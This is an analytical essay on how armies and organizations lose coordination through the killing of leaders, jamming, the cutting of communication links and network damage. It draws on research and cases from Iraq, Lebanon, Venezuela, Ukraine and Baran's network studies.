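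The researchers also meant different things by success. A group can survive even if the government wins the war, and it can disappear because it made peace. Peace Science Digest describes research that found that losing a rebel leader made a civil war more likely to end, mostly because fighting dwindled, but did not make a government victory more likely. This agrees with Johnston's first result and contradicts his second.

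Jordan gave decapitation two years to work, while Price allowed its effect to last indefinitely in one version of his model. She objected that only about 30 per cent of his decapitated groups ended within two years, and that if a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused it. Price had already compared decapitation to chemotherapy, which nobody judges by how the patient feels during treatment. Both have a point, but delay matters more to an attacker who hopes for paralysis, because a commander who needs to stop an enemy army this month gains nothing if it collapses years later.

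Johnston's design gives the strongest evidence about cause and effect because it compares attacked groups with other attacked groups, but a leader's capture can still look like the cause of a victory that was already under way. Soldiers who overrun an insurgency's last camp, for example, may capture its leader and end the war in the same year. Johnston partly allowed for this by comparing attempts of the same type, which hardly changed his estimates. Price's study covers more groups and follows them for longer, but it uses a country's wealth as a stand-in for the skill of its security forces, which is a weakness because a skilful force can both catch leaders and destroy their groups by other means.

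Jordan's 2019 book extended her research to more than 1,000 incidents against about 180 groups, according to *No Silver Bullets* in Texas National Security Review. She found that a bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that does not depend on one person help a group survive. Johnston had also cautioned that decapitation works better as part of a wider campaign than alone, so he and Jordan differ less on policy than in their headline numbers.

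More recently, Lawfare has reported that arresting a Mexican cartel boss brings a brief fall in violence, possibly because he keeps some influence from prison, but that killing one brings no fall. In both cases the cartel tends to split, and the pieces fight one another for its business. Removing a boss can therefore destroy a cartel's coordination without reducing the harm it does. Price found no reliable difference between killing and capturing terrorist leaders.

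These studies record whether groups or campaigns ended, or whether attacks became rarer. None directly measures delay or loss of coordination, so they cannot show whether an army would fight less well in the hours after its commander's death. Three recent cases give a closer view.

### Iraq, 2003

The United States opened the invasion of Iraq with an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein. On 19 March 2003 the CIA reported that he and his sons were spending the night at Dora Farms, a family compound on the edge of Baghdad. Before dawn two F-117 aircraft dropped four heavy bombs on it, and ships fired about 40 cruise missiles. Saddam was not there, and he appeared on Iraqi television within hours.

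Human Rights Watch, in *Off Target* (2003), counted 50 American air strikes on particular Iraqi leaders during the invasion. None killed its intended target. The planners often relied on intercepted satellite phone calls, which located a phone only to within about 100 metres, so a bomb could hit its aim point and still strike the wrong house. Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes, including the one on Dora Farms, and found that they killed 42 civilians.

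Yet the Iraqi army fought with very little coordination. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project*, a 2006 American military study based on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi commanders, traced much of this to Saddam. He feared a coup and an uprising more than an invasion, so he stopped neighbouring commanders from coordinating, kept most of his best troops out of Baghdad, and put a relative whom other officers considered incompetent in charge of the force guarding the city. In December 2002 he imposed a new plan to defend the capital in rings, and his generals were too afraid to object.

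On 2 April, as American troops approached the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad, Lieutenant General Raad al-Hamdani asked for reinforcements and for permission to destroy a bridge. His superiors told him that Saddam thought this advance was a deception and expected the main attack to come from Jordan. The Americans captured the bridge that day and entered Baghdad three days later.

The strikes on leaders caused none of the four outcomes. The army lost coordination, and most of it collapsed as soldiers went home, but heavy bombing, the speed of the ground advance and Saddam's own orders explain this better than the strikes do. If the bombs at Dora Farms had killed him, a more competent general might have taken over and blown up the bridge, or the government might have sought terms. American soldiers captured Saddam in December 2003, but the insurgency against them continued to grow, since he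 was not directing it.

### Hezbollah, 2024

Israel had far more success in finding and killing leaders in its war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that Iran arms. Hezbollah had been firing rockets into northern Israel since October 2023. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told his men to stop using mobile phones because he believed Israel was tracking them through the devices. Many switched to pagers that Israeli intelligence had secretly arranged to make and sell with explosives inside.

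On 17 September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of Hezbollah's pagers at once, and the next day it detonated the group's hand-held radios. According to Lebanese officials, the two attacks killed about 40 people and wounded more than 3,000, including civilians. The attacks removed members, destroyed communication channels and gave survivors reason to distrust their remaining devices. Members could meet in person instead, but on 20 September an air strike killed Ibrahim Aqil and other commanders of Hezbollah's elite assault force while they were meeting in Beirut.

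Israel began bombing rocket stores and launchers across Lebanon on 23 September and killed Nasrallah in his underground headquarters four days later. In early October it killed Hashem Safieddine, Nasrallah's cousin and expected successor. Hezbollah, which had been at war for a year, had no public head for a month until it named Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, as leader on 29 October.

Hezbollah's central command clearly lost coordination. Most estimates had put its arsenal at well over 100,000 rockets, and Israelis had feared thousands a day, but Hezbollah never fired more than a few hundred in a day. The bombing of launchers explains part of this, and some stocks may never have been as large or as usable as outsiders thought. Local units still resisted the Israeli troops who crossed the border at the start of October and killed several dozen of them, and on 24 November Hezbollah fired about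 250 rockets and drones into Israel.

Three days later a ceasefire began. Hezbollah agreed to pull its forces back from the border area and dropped Nasrallah's condition that a ceasefire in Gaza come first. This was a substantial concession, but Hezbollah kept its organization and many of its weapons. The ceasefire also required leaders who could accept its terms. Israeli aircraft bombed Beirut's southern suburbs again on 30 March 2026, according to African Eye Report's *The War in Iran*, so Israel still considered the movement worth attacking 18 months after killing Nasrallah.

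Price's results suggested that Hezbollah would survive. It was about 40 years old and had already recovered from the killing of a leader. Israel killed Abbas al-Musawi in 1992, and his successor, Nasrallah, made the movement much stronger.

### Venezuela, 2026

On 3 January 2026 US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, at a military base in Caracas. More than 150 aircraft took part in the raid, bombing air defences and other military sites around the capital. The Americans flew the couple to New York to face drug charges.

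The Venezuelan armed forces did not stop the raid, which suggests that they lost coordination that night, although surprise and American air power could have produced the same result even if every commander had stayed in contact. There was no wider collapse. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over within two days, and Foreign Policy In Focus' *Killing Leaders Doesn't Kill the System* notes that the ruling party, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the patronage that ties them together all remained in place.

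The new government then gave the United States much of what it wanted, freeing some political prisoners and opening the oil industry further to foreign companies. This is the nearest of the three cases to surrender, although the army neither laid down its arms nor lost control of the country. The raid left a leader in charge who could make concessions and had good reason to fear a second raid. She was also under pressure from American ships, which were already seizing tankers carrying Venezuelan oil. The New York Times had reported in October 2025 that Maduro had offered American companies a large share of the oil industry, so some of the concessions may not have required his removal.

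Maduro's system had already survived one succession. Its founder, Hugo Chávez, died in 2013 after choosing Maduro to follow him, and the ruling party held together.

### Which organizations are vulnerable

The evidence is strongest that a group's age influences how much losing a leader affects it. Price found the largest effect in young groups, and Jordan's data show little effect on groups older than about twenty years. An older group has usually replaced leaders before, and its members have learned what to do without instructions from one particular person.

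The evidence that small groups suffer more from losing a leader is weaker. Price expected this because small groups have fewer resources, but he found no reliable difference in his models. The idea is still plausible, given his raw counts of groups that had ended by 2008.

| Members | Ended, among groups that lost a leader | Ended, among groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
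| 100–999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

The gap is widest among the smallest groups, but only 11 of them kept their leaders, and most of those ended anyway. Jordan's 2009 study, however, found larger groups more resilient. Size may matter mainly because small groups tend to be young and have few people who could take over.

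Groups are more fragile when they depend on a leader's personal authority. The Sri Lankan insurgents of the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna relied on Rohana Wijeweera for strategy and detailed planning. Johnston recounts that Wijeweera was captured in each of their two uprisings, and that each time his subordinates failed to carry out the operations he had planned and the government soon defeated them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, lost more than 90 per cent of its members after police arrested its founder, who was the main interpreter of its mixture of Buddhist and Christian beliefs.

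Institutions help a group survive the loss of its leaders. Jordan criticized Price for treating all terrorist groups as dependent on charisma, and pointed out that al-Qaeda in Iraq had developed a bureaucracy despite the risk that enemies would capture its records. American aircraft killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006. The group named a successor within a week and later became the Islamic State. According to a 2023 NDU Press review of Jordan's book, Hamas's leadership survived 81 targeting incidents because of its bureaucracy, social services and community support. Jordan attributes the decline of Shining Path after Guzmán's capture in 1992 to weak organization and the loss of public support, so this often-cited success of decapitation involved a group that was already in trouble.

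Johnston argues that groups find it harder to mount large, complicated attacks after breaking into separate cells. In Jordan's case studies, groups that were decentralized before losing a leader withstood the loss better. Both can be right, because a cell may survive easily and still be unable to join other cells in an offensive. That result may satisfy an attacker who wants to prevent a coordinated assault, but not one who wants to eliminate the group.

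For states, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) lists similar conditions. Killing a ruler can bring down a regime if its power depends on him personally, his inner circle is losing faith in it, and it has no tested way to choose a successor. The essay's only clear example is Nazi Germany in 1945, where Hitler's death quickly ended most resistance. By then Allied armies had occupied most of the country, and Hitler's successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, still had enough authority to order the armed forces to surrender. Iran, whose leaders the United States and Israel killed in 2026, met none of the three conditions, and its regime stayed in power.

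## Jamming, cutting and faking command messages

An army can lose coherence even when all its commanders are alive and at their posts, if they cannot reach one another or trust the messages they receive. Computer scientists have studied both problems through stories about generals, because computers that exchange messages over unreliable lines face them too. They proved that some kinds of certainty are impossible, but armies are used to acting without certainty, so a jammer has to do more than make their messages doubtful.

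### Two generals and a valley

Two generals are camped on hills on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. If they attack together they will win, but a general who attacks alone will lose his division. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may catch them. *Common knowledge revisited* credits this puzzle, the coordinated attack problem, to the computer scientist Jim Gray, who introduced it in 1978.

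General A sends a messenger to General B with the words "attack at dawn". A does not know whether the messenger got through, so he wants a reply before he commits his troops. B receives the message and replies, but he cannot know whether his reply arrived, and if it did not, A may stay in camp. B therefore wants A to acknowledge the reply. A does so, but then he does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived.

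Sending more messages does not help. Suppose some rules guaranteed that the generals attack together or not at all, and that under these rules both attack after ten messages. The sender of the tenth message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Because the rules never let one general attack alone, the other must attack too, even if the tenth message never reached him. Both would therefore attack after nine messages. The same reasoning applies to the ninth message, then the eighth, and so on, until the generals attack without having communicated at all. That is impossible because they started without a plan.

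Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explained the result using common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that generals whose rules never send one of them out alone can attack only when the attack is common knowledge between them, and that no exchange of messages can create common knowledge of the attack if any message might be lost. Generals who follow such rules therefore never attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through.

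### Why armies still manage to attack

A real general will accept a small risk of failure. Suppose each messenger independently has an even chance of getting through. General A sends seven at once and attacks at dawn regardless, while General B attacks if at least one messenger reaches him. A attacks alone only if the enemy catches all seven. The probability of that is (1/2)^7 = 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. Three more messengers would bring the risk below 0.1 per cent.

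The calculation fails if one cause can stop all the messengers. Suppose they take the same path, and there is a one in ten chance that the enemy has closed it altogether. The risk that A attacks alone is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^7 ≈ 0.107

and a thousand messengers would not bring it below 10 per cent. Jamming a band of radio frequencies is like closing the path, because it silences every radio in the band together. A brigade with twenty radios of one type may therefore be easier to cut off than a brigade with one radio, one field telephone and one motorcyclist.

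The generals could also agree on a time to attack before they part. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the problem assumes the generals have no initial plan to attack, so the proof does not cover this case. With a plan, they need no messenger unless one of them wants to change it. Suppose A sees fresh enemy troops arrive during the night and decides to call off the attack. If he sends seven messengers to tell B, there is again a 0.8 per cent chance that B attacks alone. Jamming therefore does the most harm when units have to work out a new plan together, and the least when their existing plan still fits the situation.

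### Traitors and forged orders

In another version of the story, every messenger arrives but some of the generals lie. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) uses this version to study computer systems in which a faulty component gives conflicting information to different parts. One general issues an order, and the others compare what they heard. All the loyal generals must settle on the same plan, and if the general who gave the order is loyal, they must follow his order.

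In a group of three, one traitor can stop the two loyal members from acting together. Suppose a commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander gave two different orders or lieutenant 2 is lying. If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and must be obeyed, so lieutenant 1 attacks to be safe. But if the commander did give two different orders, lieutenant 2 retreats for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

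Adding a fourth general solves this. Each of the three lieutenants compares the order he received with his two colleagues' reports of theirs and follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and tells everyone to attack, a lying lieutenant can add only one false "retreat" to each loyal lieutenant's list, so both loyal lieutenants still attack. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they see the same three orders and reach the same decision.

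In general, a group with M traitors needs at least 3M + 1 members. Ten generals can cope with three traitors, and a thousand with 333.

These numbers assume that a general can misreport what another general told him. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge, lieutenant 2 cannot invent a "retreat" from a loyal commander. A commander who issues two different orders has signed both, so the lieutenants can show each other the proof and fall back on an agreed default. Bytepawn's *Lamport's Byzantine Consensus algorithm with Signatures*, a programmer's explanation, gives the new minimum as M + 2 members for M traitors, since there must be at least two loyal generals for agreement to matter. With ten traitors, signatures reduce the minimum from 31 members to 12.

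Military encryption and authentication codes serve much the same purpose as signatures, and software agents can sign their messages too. But a signature only shows that someone used the right key. It does not prevent jamming, and it does not show whether an officer is honestly reporting something false, whether the enemy has captured his radio, or whether someone tampered with the equipment before delivery, as Israel did with Hezbollah's pagers. The loyal generals may also agree on a bad plan, because a treacherous commander can send them all the same foolish order.

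### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

Three days after Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, its air force attacked Syrian anti-aircraft missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, in the east of the country. Syria sent fighters to protect its troops there. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* puts Syrian losses in three days of air combat at about 90 aircraft, with no Israeli losses. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history blog, counts 82 Syrian aircraft lost over the whole war and two Israeli planes lost to ground fire.

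Syrian pilots depended on ground controllers, who watched the battle on radar and told them where to fly. The National Interest's *How Israeli F-15s and F-16s Decimated the Syrian Air Force 88-13* quotes a Syrian pilot on the Israeli jamming. He said that his radar went black when he came within 10 to 15 kilometres of the enemy, and that the Israelis also jammed his contact with ground control. Pilots used to making their own decisions would have lost some information, but the Syrians also lost their instructions and had little training in how to fly without them.

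The jamming cannot account for the whole result. The Israelis had better aircraft and missiles, and their pilots had more training and had flown over Lebanon for years. The jamming cut the Syrian command system at its lowest level, between controller and pilot, but headquarters kept working. It went on sending pilots into a fight they could not see, and on the last day it sent larger numbers of its more modern MiG-23s. Syria would probably have lost fewer aircraft if the jamming had also stopped the order to take off.

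### Soviet radio-electronic combat

Syria had adopted ground control from the Soviet Union, whose officers had been writing about attacks on such systems for two decades. They called the subject radio-electronic combat and combined jamming with bombs and shells in a single plan. The CIA (1976) circulated a translation of a 1963 article from a secret edition of the Soviet journal *Military Thought*. The article proposed disorganizing an enemy's air defence by destroying the control posts for aircraft and missiles while jamming the radars and radio links.

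Soviet officers chose these targets because an enemy can detect a radio when it transmits. Another Soviet text, also translated by the CIA (1976), describes radio-electronic equipment as the most vulnerable element in a control system, since an attacker can find it by its emissions and then jam or destroy it. According to the CIA's *Military Thought (USSR): Combat with Enemy Electronic Equipment*, planners were to list which control points the special radio units would jam, which ones missiles, aircraft, artillery, landings or saboteurs would destroy, and how long each task would take. The plan also covered radio deception. The article recommends including all this in the ordinary plans for artillery, aircraft and other arms, with no separate plan for each. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet doctrine used jamming against the command links that firepower could not destroy.

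Artillery and jamming make up for each other's weaknesses. A destroyed headquarters stays out of action until someone replaces it, but the artillery must first find it, and headquarters move. Jamming does not need an exact location, but its effect ends when the jammer stops, and a jammer is a strong transmitter that the enemy can find and shell.

The Soviet army designed this doctrine for a war in Europe that it never fought. The opening attack on Iraq's air defences in 1991 used similar methods. Russian writers later went further, and the Department of Defense's *Russian Views on Electronic and Information Warfare* records a "formula for success" in which an army first wins superiority on the air waves, then in the air, and only then sends in its troops.

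### Guided weapons and drones in Ukraine

Since 2022 Russia has tried to apply this formula in Ukraine on a very large scale. The clearest measurements are for weapons that steer by satellite signals, such as Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a committee of the U.S. Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur had hit about 70 per cent of its targets when Ukraine first used it, and 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The Washington Post reported that May that confidential Ukrainian assessments also put the shell's success rate below 10 per cent, but showed it falling over several months. Ukraine stopped using the shell.

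Jamming also disrupted drones, because most need a radio link to a pilot. The Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming.

Both armies responded by making drones that depend less on radio. Some unroll a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. Jammers cannot disrupt the signals in the cable, but it limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag. With other drones, the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Once a drone is flying without a link, however,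 the pilot cannot call it back.

Cable and self-guidance let an individual weapon work despite jamming, but they do not give a commander a live view of the front or let dispersed units talk to one another. For that, both sides came to rely on Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, which is hard to jam.

### Russia loses Starlink

SpaceX never officially supplied Russia, but Russian units bought Starlink terminals through middlemen and registered them to people in other countries. The units used them to watch drone video at headquarters, direct artillery, and guide small assault groups from one position to the next. From late 2025 they also mounted terminals on attack drones. After a drone that reportedly carried one hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region on 27 January 2026, killing six people, Ukraine and SpaceX acted within days. According to The Insider's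 *No connection*, they first blocked terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour. At the start of February, SpaceX disconnected every terminal in the war zone that was not on a Ukrainian list of approved devices.

The network's owner carried out this attack on links alone, without firing a shot or using a jammer. It disconnected thousands of Russian terminals at once. One Ukrainian veteran, quoted in UNIAN's *Россия без Starlink* ("Russia without Starlink"), puts the number at about 50,000. Russian units went back to radios and field telephones, and pro-war bloggers complained that command had slipped back to the methods of 2022 or 2023. The effect was worst near the front, because headquarters in the rear could use cables. Euromaidan Press's *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* notes that units with no backup were cut off.

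Several people tried to measure the damage:

| Measure | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to send live video | Fell to an eleventh | Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov |
| Effectiveness of Russian drone attacks near the front | Fell by 20–40% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation |
| Combat engagements per day | 338 on 1 February, no more than 200 from 2 to 8 February | Ukrainian General Staff |
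| Territory Ukraine retook, January to March | About 400 square kilometres | U.S. Special Inspector General |

The fall in engagements is weaker evidence than it looks. The Insider also reports that Russia averaged about 180 attacks a day in January and February, so 1 February was the unusual day and the following week was close to normal. Estimates of the territory retaken in the first week of the counter-attack range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres.

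Russian units had become less able to coordinate. In *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak told Kitachayev (2026) that infantry no longer knew what was happening to their left and right. Ukrainian drone operators reported Russian units firing on one another. Commanders had also lost the live video they used to check their subordinates' reports. The Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia's communications problems* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found Russian commanders working from maps that exaggerated Russian gains. Losing a link can thus leave an army's own false reports in circulation.

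The cutoff was only one cause of this. In the same weeks, the Kremlin was restricting Telegram, the messaging app many Russian soldiers relied on. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, called the two together a double blow but thought the army could replace both services. Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, and Mondo's *Ukrajina jednim potezom izazvala haos na frontu* ("Ukraine caused chaos at the front in one move") quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying the southern operation began a month before the decision on Starlink. The cutoff probably helped an offensive that was already under way.

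The most careful official judgement is the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency's finding that the cutoff "temporarily yet significantly degraded" Russian capabilities, cited in *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, 2026). According to the same report, Russian C2 was still more effective than Ukraine's in those three months, but C2 alone gave neither country a decisive advantage. The Russian front did not collapse, and at the end of March Russia began its spring offensive.

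Stupak had expected Russia to need about three months, possibly longer, to find a replacement. By the end of June, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, Russian forces had largely restored their command and control. Some early improvisations went badly, as when units put large antennas on the roofs of tall buildings, where Ukrainian drones could see them from kilometres away. Other units linked forward positions through chains of Wi-Fi relays, laid cable, or used satellites belonging to the gas company Gazprom. In November, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026) reported a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russia was already using its own new satellite network, Rassvet.

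The Konrad Adenauer Foundation forecast that Russia would find no adequate replacement for Starlink for three to five years. That is consistent with this recovery, because Russia can command its army without an equal to Starlink, as it did before it had any terminals. Cutting a link that an enemy adopted recently mostly sends him back to his older methods. Ukraine gained some months in which Russian units were slower and more confused, and it had an offensive ready to take advantage of that time.

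### Ukraine loses part of the same network

Ukraine depended on SpaceX even more heavily, with about 200,000 Starlink terminals in the country by the autumn of 2025. Its longer-range attack drones used Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under American government contracts. In mid-October 2026 the drones began to lose their connection when they flew faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Slower drones are easier to shoot down, and slow interceptors cannot catch the jet-powered drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities.

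*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites figures from the Ukrainian analysis group Oko Hora showing that recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71 per cent below the previous month's average. One unit lost more than a million dollars' worth of drones in a night. A single day is a small sample, and if the group counts strikes from drone footage, as such groups usually do, broken links would also have left some hits unrecorded. The limits ended on 24 October and returned in November. According to *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026), a Ukrainian official then claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day, while SpaceX denied making any change. If every mission did fail, the failure did not last. In Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, pilots told the Wall Street Journal that they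 were still hitting vehicles but needed more drones for each target.

The same article attributes the October limits to an order by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Musk has denied responsibility for the restrictions on Starshield. The restrictions still applied in late November, and military sources told the Kyiv Independent that they covered only the territory Russia occupies.

Ukrainian crews tried mobile-phone networks, drones that relay signals to other drones, and an Israeli satellite service. Phone networks reach only some areas and are easier to jam, relays are expensive and delay the video, and the Israeli service needs specialists on hand. Many drones would also have to go back to the factory before they could use anything but SpaceX's equipment. Thousands of crews were spread along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres, but their links all ran through one company in another country.

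### Jamming or listening

An attacker who jams a channel can no longer listen in on it. Jamming also shows the enemy that the channel has been discovered, and the enemy may move to one the attacker has not found. Commanders therefore have to decide whether blocking the enemy's messages or listening to them is more useful at a given moment.

Whether to jam or listen depends largely on how much time there is to use what one hears. Suppose the defenders of the far bank in the river crossing can follow the attacking brigade's radio reports. On the evening before the assault, they may learn which sites have working rafts and roughly when the boats will leave, and can move guns to meet them. Once the boats are in the water, a report is out of date almost as soon as the defenders understand it. Jamming is then more useful, because the attackers' artillery and smoke crews have to coordinate with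 the boats within minutes.

An attacker can sometimes both disrupt the enemy's communications and listen to them by closing a secure channel and leaving an insecure one open. This happened when many Russian units replaced Starlink with ordinary radio. Fedorov said that radio intercepts rose considerably while video fell. Moise (2026), in *Blocarea Starlink reduce capacitatea de coordonare pe front a trupelor rusești* ("The Starlink block reduces Russian troops' ability to coordinate at the front"), cites a BBC interview in which a Ukrainian soldier said the Russians' actions were easier to understand after they switched to radio.

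Britain did the same to Germany at the start of the First World War. On 5 August 1914 a British ship cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables to the Atlantic, so German diplomats had to send messages overseas by radio or over lines that other countries controlled. In January 1917 the foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used such a line to offer Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers read the telegram, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war that April.

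Losing a channel also makes people easier to deceive, because they want it back. After the Starlink cutoff, a Ukrainian volunteer group called InformNapalm posed online as a service that could reconnect Russian terminals. The group says soldiers sent it the details of 2,425 terminals, some with payment, and that Ukrainian artillery and drones struck some of the terminals' positions near the front. The BBC could not verify this. The group's spokesman, Mykhailo Makaruk, said the Russians no longer trusted one another.

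## How the shape of a network decides what an attack achieves

When SpaceX disconnected the Russian Starlink terminals, units with no second channel suffered most. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, tried to calculate how many spare connections several hundred military stations would need to keep communicating after a nuclear attack. The U.S. Air Force paid for the study, *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), and its preface places it within RAND's research on command and control.

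### Baran's three networks

Baran drew a centralized, a decentralized and a distributed network. A single bomb on the hub can silence the centralized one. The decentralized one, which joins several stars into a larger star, can survive some losses, but destroying a few hubs breaks it up. In the distributed one, each station connects to its neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net.

Baran measured a network's survival by counting the stations that survived the attack and could still reach the largest group of survivors. He treated smaller groups as useless because he wanted to know whether the stations could still work together as a whole.

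Baran then varied the number of links. The smallest network that joins every station has about one link per station, which he called redundancy level one. A level-three network has three times as many links, and since each link has two ends, a station in the middle connects to about six others. Baran simulated attacks on 324 stations arranged in an 18-by-18 grid, giving every station the same chance of destruction. At level three, the network lost little beyond the destroyed stations themselves, even under very heavy attacks. Adding links beyond level three or four made little difference.

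As the attacks grew heavier, the network held up to a certain point and then deteriorated rapidly. It was even less sensitive to the loss of links. With every station working, about half the links could be out of service at any time without much effect.

Baran also considered an attacker who tries to cut the network in two along a line of 32 links, using weapons that each have an even chance of cutting a link. To be more than 90 per cent sure of cutting every link, the attacker needs nine weapons per link, or 288 in all. Each half can still communicate internally after the split.

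Spare links help only if the network can route messages over them. Baran compared his network, in which each station passed a message along whatever route still worked, with one in which each pair of stations had three separate routes fixed in advance. Under the same damage, the fixed routes failed much sooner. A battalion with three radios but instructions that name only one headquarters has a similar problem.

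Spare links, like the messengers in the valley, help only if no single cause can stop them all. Baran had already set this condition in *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962).

### Eleven people out of 1,011

Suppose an organization has one head, ten section heads and 1,000 members, 100 in each section. Members talk only to their section head, and section heads talk only to the head. This is Baran's decentralized shape. An attacker who removes the head and the ten section heads removes 1.1 per cent of the people and leaves the 1,000 members with no connection to anyone.

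The section heads matter more here than the head. Removing the head alone leaves ten sections of 101 people whose members can still reach one another, while removing the ten section heads isolates every member and the head. An attacker can also separate the head from all ten sections by cutting ten of the 1,010 links.

If accident or illness removes 11 people at random, there is only about an 11 per cent chance that any of the leaders is among them. The organization therefore withstands random losses well but is very vulnerable to an attacker who has its staff list and can target the leaders.

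Now suppose that 1,000 people have no leaders and that each is in contact with four others on average, chosen at random. That takes 2,000 links, about twice as many as the hierarchy. Removing the 11 best-connected people destroys only about 5 per cent of the links, and nearly everyone else stays connected.

### The breaking point of a random network

The point at which a random network falls apart follows from a short argument. Let *k* be the average number of links per member. Suppose a message reaches someone over one link. He has, on average, *k* other links on which to pass it on. (The average is not *k* − 1, because well-connected people are more likely to receive the message in the first place.) If an attacker has removed a fraction *f* of the members at random, only *k*(1 − *f*) of those links lead to someone who is still there. While that number is above one, the message can keep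 spreading through a large part of the network. Below one, it soon dies out. The breaking point is where the number equals one:

*k*(1 − *f*) = 1, so *f* = 1 − 1/*k*

*Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field, gives a formula for the share of members a random network can lose before it breaks apart. A network with two links per member breaks apart when about 50 per cent of its members have gone, one with four links at about 75 per cent, and one with ten at about 90 per cent. The formula comes from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies when scattered pieces join into one connected whole.

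The formula is the same for cutting links. If the attacker cuts a random fraction *f* of the links but removes no members, a message again has *k*(1 − *f*) usable links at each step, so a network with four links per member breaks when 75 per cent of them are gone. *Evolution of networks*, another review, also places the thresholds for removing members and cutting links at the same point. But after removing 75 per cent of the members the attacker faces 250 scattered people, whereas after cutting 75 per cent of the links he still faces all 1,000, who may find new ways to talk.

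The network shrinks well before it breaks. For 1,000 members with four links each, the theory gives these approximate sizes for the largest group still in contact:

| Share removed at random | Members removed: survivors | Members removed: largest group | Links cut: largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 980 | 980 |
| 25% | 750 | 705 | 940 |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 800 |
| 70% | 300 | 95 | 315 |

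An attacker who knows which members have the most links needs to remove fewer people. In the same network, about 37 per cent of the members have five or more links. If he removes all of them, each remaining person who receives a message can pass it on to only 0.95 others on average, which is just low enough to break up the network. But he has to find and remove about 360 people, compared with 11 in the hierarchy.

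### Networks with hubs

Many real networks are neither strict hierarchies nor random. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) studies networks that grow as new members connect mostly to those that already have many links. Most members end up with few links, and a handful become hubs. The paper calls these networks scale-free.

Researchers compared a scale-free network with a random one, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Removing 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes, because almost all the lost nodes were minor ones. Removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled the distance, and the network broke up once it had lost the best-connected 18 per cent. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 interconnected networks, the breaking point was about 3 per cent, or fewer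 than 200 hubs.

Other physicists confirmed the main result mathematically. Cohen, Erez and colleagues showed in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* that a very large network of this type has no breaking point under random loss. Callaway and colleagues calculated in *Network robustness and fragility* that a network resembling the Internet could lose more than 80 per cent of its nodes at random and still have a large connected group.

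Some of the original claims have not held up. Albert and colleagues reported that their random network, which had four links per node, broke up after losing about 28 per cent of its nodes, whether they removed nodes at random or the best-connected first. The formula above gives 75 per cent for random loss, and a later review by two of the three authors, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, derives the same formula. *Nature* printed a one-page *Erratum* (2001) to the original paper before the review appeared.

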